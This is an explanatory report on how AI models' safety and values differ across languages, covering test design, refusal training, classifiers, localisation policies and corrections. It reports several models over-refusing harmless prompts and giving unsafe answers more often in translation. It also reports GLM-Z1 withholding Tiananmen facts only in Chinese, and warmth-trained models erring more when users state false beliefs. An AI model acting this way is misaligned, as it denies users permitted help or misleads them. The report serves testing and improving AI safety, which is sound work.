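To show that the rate of unsafe answers is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 prompts in each language, or 180,000 for 60 languages, with no unsafe answers. If one unsafe answer turns up, the tester needs about 4,700 prompts per language.

The rule assumes that the prompts are independent, and variants of the same request are not. MSafeTemp has up to 15 harmful variants of each of 200 requests in each language, which makes 3,000 prompts. If the correlation between results for variants of the same request were 0.2 (an invented figure), they would be worth only

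3,000 ÷ (1 + 14 × 0.2) = 789

independent prompts, and a clean result would rule out only rates above 0.38%. The variants are still useful for finding weaknesses. Neuwinger and colleagues found that testing a single variant of each template missed roughly half of the templates that could produce an unsafe answer.

Errors by the judge also limit what a test can show. If a model judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 200, it will raise about 15 false alarms in 3,000 replies, and a fluent reader will have to check each one. Unsafe answers that the judge misses are harder to find because they aren't flagged. The reader should therefore check a random sample of the replies that the judge passed, especially in languages the judge handles poorly.

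### Where current models stand

Neuwinger and colleagues published results for eight open models in October 2026. The table gives results for seven of these models on the 200 requests, which come from HarmBench, an English safety test. The last two columns are averages over up to 60 languages.

| Model | Unsafe answers, original English (%) | Unsafe answers, translated (%) | Refusals of harmless prompts (%) |
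|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 31.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 4.6 |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 5.3 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 0.0 | 1.9 | 25.1 |

OLMo had no failures on 200 English prompts, so a test in English alone would have found no problem. Its true failure rate in English could be as high as 1.5%, but that is still far below 13.7%. Llama did worse in English than in translation, contrary to the usual expectation. The templates may explain part of that difference, because the translated prompts contain new terms and sometimes new phrasing, while the English column uses the original requests. Comparing the translated prompts with English prompts made from the same templates would be cleaner.

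Qwen3.5 has the best balance here, but it refused 17.0% of harmless prompts in the study's other test set, so its low over-refusal rate depends on the questions. Averages over many languages can also hide a serious failure in one of them. A model that failed 24% of the time in one language and never in 59 others would average 0.4%. Developers who serve a particular country should check the result for its language rather than rely on the average.

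One OpenAI model graded all of these replies, including those from OpenAI's own GPT-OSS. Two models from another developer confirmed the direction of the main results on a sample of 5,000 replies.

*Section 8*, a summary of the safety results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its commercial model Claude Mythos Preview, reports minimal differences between Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. This suggests that a leading model can have almost equally strong safeguards in several widely spoken languages. The results don't cover Hausa or Javanese, where problems are more likely. Overall, the model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests and refused only 0.06% of harmless ones. The subject of a request mattered much more than its language, since the model failed on over 25% of harmful requests about illegal and controlled substances.

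Later models are not necessarily safer. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that the underlying model rarely refused harmless requests but gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It also reports that output quality varies by language. Safety instructions in the Claude.ai app improved how the model handled harmful requests, so testers should check the product people will use, with its instructions and filters in place.

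### Training refusals in more languages

Developers can add harmful and harmless examples in many languages to post-training. MSafeTemp has test data in 60 languages and training data in 44. Neuwinger and colleagues used the training data on four small chat models. They first applied supervised fine-tuning with a mixture of refusals, helpful answers to harmless prompts and general instructions. They then used DPO to train each model on preferences between its own replies. Each cell in the table gives the result before training, after fine-tuning and after DPO.

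| Model | Unsafe answers (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Maths score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 → 3.0 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 13.4 → 6.3 | 63.3 → 50.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 2.3 → 3.0 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 13.5 → 6.0 | 80.2 → 72.8 → 72.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 → 1.7 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 14.1 → 5.3 | 84.0 → 67.9 → 68.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 21.5 → 4.3 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 28.4 → 19.8 | 83.0 → 75.6 → 76.2 |

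Unsafe answers became rarer in all four models, and languages outside the training set improved almost as much as those in it. A model that learns to refuse in enough languages can evidently carry this over to others. For OLMo, though, most of the gain in safety came with an equally large rise in over-refusal, from 2.7% to 19.8%. All four models also lost between 7 and 16 points on maths problems, which Neuwinger and colleagues suspect may be due to the quality of the general instructions in the mixture.

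The test prompts came from different requests than the training prompts, but the same template method produced both, which may make the results look better than they are. On a separate multilingual test of toxic output, two of the models improved slightly and the other two got slightly worse.

Self-distillation does not require example replies in any language. Qin and colleagues used two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. The student received a harmful request in, say, Bengali. The teacher received the same request in both Bengali and English, with an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali. Training then moved the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's, so that the student would respond to the Bengali request alone as the teacher responded to both versions.

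Some tokens matter more than others, because the first few words often decide whether a reply is a refusal. The method therefore gives each token a weight before adjusting the weights to a common scale:

weight = (1 − u) × (1 − p)

Here u is the teacher's uncertainty, from 0 to 1, and p is the probability the student gives to the teacher's preferred token. In an invented example, if the teacher is nearly certain (u = 0.1) and the student disagrees (p = 0.2), the weight is 0.72. If the teacher is unsure (u = 0.7) and the student mostly agrees (p = 0.8), the weight is 0.06.

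Qin and colleagues trained models on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali and tested them in ten languages. In the small Llama 3, the average failure rate fell from 21.2% to 2.0%. In Swahili, which was not part of the training, it fell from 69.5% to 4.1%, and almost none of this drop was due to invalid replies. The average fell to 3.3% even without the weights, so most of the improvement came from the teacher and student arrangement. The model's score on a multilingual knowledge test stayed at 48.2%, and its maths score rose by two points. When they gave the teacher a correct refusal to copy instead of the English request, the knowledge score fell to 18.6%.

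Self-distillation can pass on only what the model already does well in English. If the model doesn't recognise a local slur or extremist group in English, this training won't teach it to do so in other languages. Knowledge and maths scores don't measure whether the trained model has begun to refuse harmless requests, which may happen after training on harmful ones. Anyone who uses self-distillation should therefore repeat the test with harmless prompts in each language.

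### Filters outside the model

A safety classifier is a separate model that checks a prompt or a reply and can block it. Because it leaves the chat model unchanged, it cannot reduce that model's ability at maths, and developers can use the same classifier with several models. Lemofouet and colleagues describe several classifiers built for particular regions. CultureGuard was trained on 386,000 examples in nine languages, adapted to local cultures and checked by native speakers. It performed better outside English than classifiers trained on translated English data. SEALGuard, which covers nine languages used in Southeast Asia, improved the rate of successful defence by 48% over LlamaGuard, a filter designed mainly for English.

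Translation can help or hurt a safeguard, depending on whether it is applied to the training data or to the messages being checked. LionGuard 2, a classifier for Singapore, performed worse when its developers added roughly translated training examples. Another study in the review found that for most low-resource languages, translating a message into English and then checking it for toxicity worked better than using a multilingual classifier. A translated message may lose some local meaning, but an English classifier can still recognise many common kinds of abuse. A classifier trained on poor translations learns from text that its users would not write.

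Classifiers used as filters can also cause over-refusal. Anthropic acknowledges that the cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5.1 still block some harmless requests out of caution. A chat model that answers harmless questions equally well in English and Thai may still serve Thai speakers worse if its filter blocks more harmless requests in Thai. A tester can find out whether the model or the filter is responsible by running the same harmless prompts with the filter on and off.

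## Deciding which differences to keep and correcting the others

A difference between languages can appear consistently in tests and still not be a fault. A French speaker who asks a bank's chatbot about a loan probably expects to be addressed as "vous", but also expects the chatbot to calculate the same repayments as it would in English. Most differences researchers have measured are harder to classify than these, and developers have published few rules for handling them.

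### The case for adapting to the language

Languages have their own conventions for politeness, directness and praise, and a model that doesn't follow them can sound rude or cold. Anthropic thinks Claude may express different values in different languages partly because it responds to these conventions.

Uniform behaviour would not be neutral, because for most models the common standard would come from English. Pourdavood found that Claude's answers to the World Values Survey were closest to those of people in Northern European and English-speaking countries. On most of the 55 questions, its answers fell outside the range of all 90 countries in the comparison. When users mentioned their own culture, Claude changed how it framed its advice but not the position it took. Making Claude's answers in every language match its English ones would therefore spread a set of positions that no surveyed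 country fully shares.

However, language is a crude guide to culture. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), models answered the same questions for each of 14 Arabic-speaking countries. They gave the same answer for all 14 countries on 66.5% of questions when the prompt was in Arabic, and on 46.5% when it was in English. A model that adapts to Arabic may therefore be adapting to a generic Arab profile that doesn't match any particular country.

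### The case for uniformity

People should get the same facts, verdicts and protection whatever language they write in. For example, a question about voting should get as complete an answer in Spanish as in English.

Adapting to the language can also override what users have said about themselves. Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, describe a British user who asks a question about literature. The model answers with Shakespeare in English and Cervantes in Spanish, even though the user gives their nationality both times. They treat this as a failure to follow instructions. They do not object to adaptation when the user has given no such information, and consider it often appropriate for questions whose answers depend on place.

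A model can give the same bad answer in every language, so consistency alone is not enough. In *The Alignment Veto*, the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B was the most consistent model between English and local languages but among the worst at matching the views of the countries concerned.

Both cases allow a model to adapt its manner to the language and its content to a country the user has named. They differ only on how much a model should infer from the language alone.

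### What developers have committed to

OpenAI has the most explicit rules on localisation, the deliberate adaptation of a model to a country, language or culture. Its *Model Spec* (2025) ranks the rules for how its models should behave by authority. Context alone can override the lowest-ranked rules, called "guidelines". In ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products, localisation may override only guidelines, except where the law requires more. The rule that the assistant should present information objectively ranks higher, so localisation cannot change it.

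OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) sets limits on how national versions of ChatGPT can differ, such as a pilot for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum. Localisation may affect language or tone, but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law forces OpenAI to leave something out, each affected reply will state what kind of information is missing and why. Replies will also identify any information that localisation has added.

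These commitments have gaps. OpenAI encourages companies that build products on its models to follow the same principles but does not require them to. The rule against avoiding a topic because it is controversial is only a guideline, so localisation could weaken it, although a separate rule against pursuing an agenda also covers refusals to discuss such topics. The localisation policy concerns changes that OpenAI makes on purpose, while most of the differences in the tests were probably accidental. GPT-5.5's more favourable description of China's government in Chinese would still conflict with the rule on objectivity, but OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the *Model Spec*.

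Anthropic has set a standard for facts but not for tone. *Claude's Constitution* asks for accurate and comprehensive answers on politically sensitive topics, and notes that what people consider appropriate may vary across regions and cultures. Anthropic did not deliberately choose the differences it found between languages. It says that the constitution does not specify how Claude's values should vary by language, and that it does not know how much variation is desirable or what speakers of each language want.

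Some national projects write their own standards. The developers of the Swiss model Apertus drew up a Swiss AI Charter with 11 articles. According to The Decoder's *Swiss AI Initiative introduces Apertus as a fully open language model*, the charter is based on constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus-building. In a survey by Hernández-Cano and colleagues, respondents ranked the article on knowledge and reasoning as by far the most important. The developers then used a model to score replies on controversial issues against the charter, and trained Apertus on the scores. The charter adapts the model to a country rather than a language, so a German speaker in Zurich and an Italian speaker in Lugano are supposed to get replies that follow the same principles.

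In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) argue for a similar document in Denmark. They say that without one, a national model would take its norms from the large commercial developers, whose models suit every country and are "fully accountable nowhere". They propose that citizens suggest provisions and a committee of citizens and developers decides on them. They simulated this process with 1,000 citizens and a 50-seat committee, half of it developers. In at least 95% of runs, the process kept harmful provisions to a tenth or less, as long as no more than 55% of citizens were trying to insert them. But the simulated developers always acted in good faith, which a sceptical citizen might doubt of real ones.

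### One business plan in Hindi and Russian

Anthropic's business plan example shows how hard it is to separate tone from substance. Suppose Claude finds the same two weaknesses whether it replies in Hindi or Russian: an optimistic sales forecast and too little cash for the first year. In Hindi, it praises the idea and presents the weaknesses as things to work on next, while in Russian it opens with the cash shortage and asks for evidence to support the forecast. Given the same facts, the Hindi speaker may invest savings that the Russian speaker would keep. OpenAI's rule protects the balance of facts as well as their substance, so a strict reading of "balance" might rule out this difference.

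The Hindi and Russian readers may also reach the same verdict despite the difference in tone. If Hindi speakers are used to praise at the start of any feedback, they may discount it. A blunt reply would then make the plan seem worse in Hindi than in Russian, and making the tone uniform would create the unequal verdict it was meant to prevent. The reader's conclusion is what matters, and counting warm and rigorous values doesn't measure it. Anthropic has not yet measured the effect on users.

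A tester could measure it by asking Hindi and Russian speakers to rate the plan out of ten after reading only Claude's feedback. Since one group may be more optimistic about business in general, other readers in each language should rate the plan from a plain list of the same strengths and weaknesses. The effect of the framing is then

difference = (Hindi feedback − Hindi list) − (Russian feedback − Russian list)

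If the average ratings were 7.0 and 5.5 in Hindi, and 5.2 and 5.0 in Russian (invented figures), the difference would be 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3 points. This would mean that the Hindi framing made the plan look better than the facts justify. A result near zero would mean that the warmth affected only the tone.

Changing a model's tone can also affect how accurate its answers are. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models on real chatbot replies rewritten to sound warmer but keep the same content. The models' error rates on questions about medicine, general knowledge and conspiracy theories rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when users stated a false belief. Two models trained on cold rewrites of the same replies did about as well as before or better, so the warmth seems to have caused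 the extra errors.

The researchers changed the models' tone through extra training and did not compare languages, so their finding does not show that Claude is less accurate in Hindi. But it does mean nobody should assume, without checking, that a warmer reply is equally accurate.

### Four questions to ask about a difference

A tester who has found a difference can decide what to do about it by asking four questions, in this order:

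1. Is it real? It should persist with new translations, several wordings and a judge that the tester has checked in both languages.
2. Does it change facts, verdicts or safety? If so, the developer should correct it, unless the law requires it. Correct answers that differ because the user has named different countries are not a fault.
3. Do speakers of the language want it? If they do not, there is no reason to keep it.
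4. Can the developer disclose it? A difference that the developer would be embarrassed to explain to users is probably not a courtesy.

Settling the second question requires answers that someone has checked, because measuring consistency is not enough. *MMA-ASIA* (2025) reports that Claude answered questions about Mongolian culture consistently in Mongolian and English only 65.2% of the time, and that every open model did so less than half the time. These figures show that the models give wrong answers in at least one language, but not which one, because the measure ignores whether the answers are right.

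For the third question, native speakers could choose between two replies with the same content, one adapted and one not. They may well disagree. Beltoft and colleagues suggest marking a provision as contested if the disagreement persists after informed discussion, belongs to a group rather than a few individuals, and concerns values rather than facts. The model could then use the majority's preference by default and offer the alternative as a setting. But people may prefer feedback because it flatters them, which is why the question about facts and verdicts comes first.

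**Advice about conflicts.** In the study of personal dilemmas, models recommended confrontation less often, on average, in 12 other languages than in English. The style differences in that study mostly remained after stricter checks on the translations, so this difference is probably real too. Either answer is acceptable for a quarrel about housework, but one might be wrong when there is a threat of violence, so those cases need a separate check. Nobody has asked speakers of the 12 languages what they want. A developer could reasonably leave this difference alone for now, mention it in the documentation and commission that research.

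**Voting information in Spanish.** The chatbots in the ISD test gave accurate and complete answers considerably less often in Spanish than in English. With 900 replies in each language, the overall gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Developers should correct it, whatever Spanish speakers think of the tone, because wrong or missing voting information can cause someone to lose their vote. A notice that Spanish answers may be incomplete would be honest but would not excuse the gap.

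**Refusals about Tiananmen in Chinese.** GLM-Z1 refused questions about Tiananmen only when they were asked in Chinese, so it was withholding information it had. Chinese law might explain this, but many people who write in Chinese live in Singapore, Taiwan or Canada. A legal restriction should depend on where the service operates rather than on the user's language, and the user should be able to see that it applies. In a related example from OpenAI, an assistant describes Tiananmen Square as a historic site and leaves out 1989. OpenAI classes that answer as a violation, even though everything in it could be true.

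### System instructions

The easiest correction is for the developer to add an instruction to every conversation. LM Studio's *Apertus v1.5* lists instructions for the Swiss model to put accuracy before style and adapt its formality to the context. An instruction like this can fix replies that are too casual in German, and developers can change it in minutes.

An instruction in the prompt will probably not change what a model knows or believes. Pourdavood's result suggests that with Claude, cultural information in the prompt affects little besides the framing. An instruction about tone can also have side effects. When Ibrahim and colleagues told two models to be warm, error rates rose less consistently than when they trained models to be warm, but still by up to 14 percentage points when users held false beliefs.

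### Training for agreement

Resck and colleagues compared instructions with steering and preference training. They asked three models multiple-choice questions about everyday life in eight languages, and measured

agreement = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

where "observed" is the share of language pairs that gave the same answer and "chance" is the share expected from how often the model chooses each option. If five languages give one answer and three give another, 13 of the 28 pairs agree. Each invalid reply counts as a separate answer, so garbled text cannot pass for agreement.

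For each question, the preference training taught the model to prefer, in all eight languages, the answer it had given in the most languages.

| Agreement across eight languages | Qwen 2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.309 | 0.409 | 0.581 |
| Consistent examples in the prompt | 0.351 | 0.436 | 0.573 |
| Steering towards a nationality | 0.309 | 0.412 | 0.581 |
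| Stating a nationality | 0.324 | 0.424 | 0.618 |
| Preference training | 0.405 | 0.484 | 0.658 |

The figures for steering and for stating a nationality are averages over eight nationalities. The standard errors are around 0.03, so some of the smaller gains may be due to chance. Preference training worked best, but the answers in different languages were still far from full agreement.

The training also lowered Llama's accuracy on questions about the eight countries from 69.8% to 62.0%. When told the user's nationality, Llama gave an answer that matched it 43.1% of the time, down from 49.9%. A milder version of the training recovered most of these losses. The other two models changed much less. Since the method rewards the most common answer whether or not it is right, it cannot correct an error that most languages share. Resck and colleagues warn that someone could use such training to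 impose one culture's answers on everyone, and they recommend the method only where the user's stated identity makes clear which culture applies.

### More balanced training data

Of these corrections, only better data can supply knowledge the model lacks. For instance, models learned more about Japanese culture only from Japanese text. But improving the data is slow and expensive, and a company that merely uses a model cannot do it.

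A developer who adds Chinese web pages to the training data without checking them could worsen a model's political slant, since Chinese state media shifted a model's political answers in the training experiment. Balanced data also does not ensure that safeguards work equally well across languages. Apertus 70B was trained on unusually multilingual data, but it still gave unsafe answers more often to translated harmful requests than to the English originals.

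### Steering values

Developers with access to a model's internals can also steer its values without retraining it. The September 2026 study *Same Values, Different Languages?* steered four open models towards 12 Chinese social values, including harmony, patriotism and the rule of law. To find the directions for steering, the researchers used dilemmas in which one choice upheld a value and the other sacrificed it. The models then rated how well the first choice matched their own.

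In the main test, ratings rose in all four languages, by an average of 5.9 points on a 100-point scale. The gap between the highest- and lowest-rated languages fell from 27.8 points to 9.8 in Mistral 7B, but grew from 6.8 to 7.8 in Llama 3.1 8B because Russian gained 18 points and went from the lowest rating to the highest. A developer who wants equal behaviour would have to adjust the strength for each language and measure again.

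Steering lowered Qwen3-8B's general knowledge scores only slightly, by 0.28 points on science questions and 0.49 on the humanities. But it changes a model's preferences and cannot supply missing facts, such as a voting deadline. Someone must also still choose whose values to steer toward. The 12 values are those China's government promotes as core socialist values, and the researchers based the dilemmas on reports in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. Directions found in Chinese worked in all five other languages tested, so a technique that could remove accidental differences could also give speakers of Spanish or Arabic answers that reflect one government's priorities, without telling them.

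### Translating behind the scenes

An app can translate a Hindi question into English, have the model answer in English, and translate the answer back. This gives Hindi speakers the model's best-developed knowledge and refusals. Jain and Chopra's results suggest that it could help, since English answers translated into Hindi still scored higher than answers written in Hindi.

The app would also carry over anything wrong or foreign in the English answer. It might answer a question about dinner with an American mealtime, and it would recommend confrontation in a quarrel as often as it does in English. English uses "you" for both "tum" and "aap", so the translator has to guess how formal the reply should be. Translation also adds its own errors, which are most likely in the low-resource languages that need the help most. For Chinese political questions, the method would replace the slant of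 Chinese text with that of English text, which may be smaller.

### Why all four tests have to be run again

Correcting one difference can change other behaviour too. Worked examples in English improved one model's maths but made it give most of its answers in a language other than the user's. Safety training made small models refuse more harmful requests, but it also made one of them refuse many more harmless ones. Testing only the behaviour the developer meant to change would have missed both side effects.

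Standard tests may also miss the damage. The warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained refused harmful requests about as often as before, and nearly all of them kept their scores on two common tests of knowledge and maths. But they made more errors on factual questions with real consequences. Their error rate was 6.8 percentage points higher than the original models' on the plain questions, and the largest gap was 11.9 points, when users said they were sad.

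Suppose a developer tells Claude to be as critical of business plans in Hindi as it is in Russian. If the instruction is in English, the prompt now mixes languages, so the tester should check that Claude still replies in Hindi. Hindi speakers should also judge whether the replies now sound harsh. The content test should include discouraged users and users with false beliefs about their market. The refusal test should include harmless plans that look risky, such as one for a pharmacy, in case the model has also become more reluctant to help. All of these tests should use prompts that the developer did not use to design the correction, including some in languages the developer did not mean to change.
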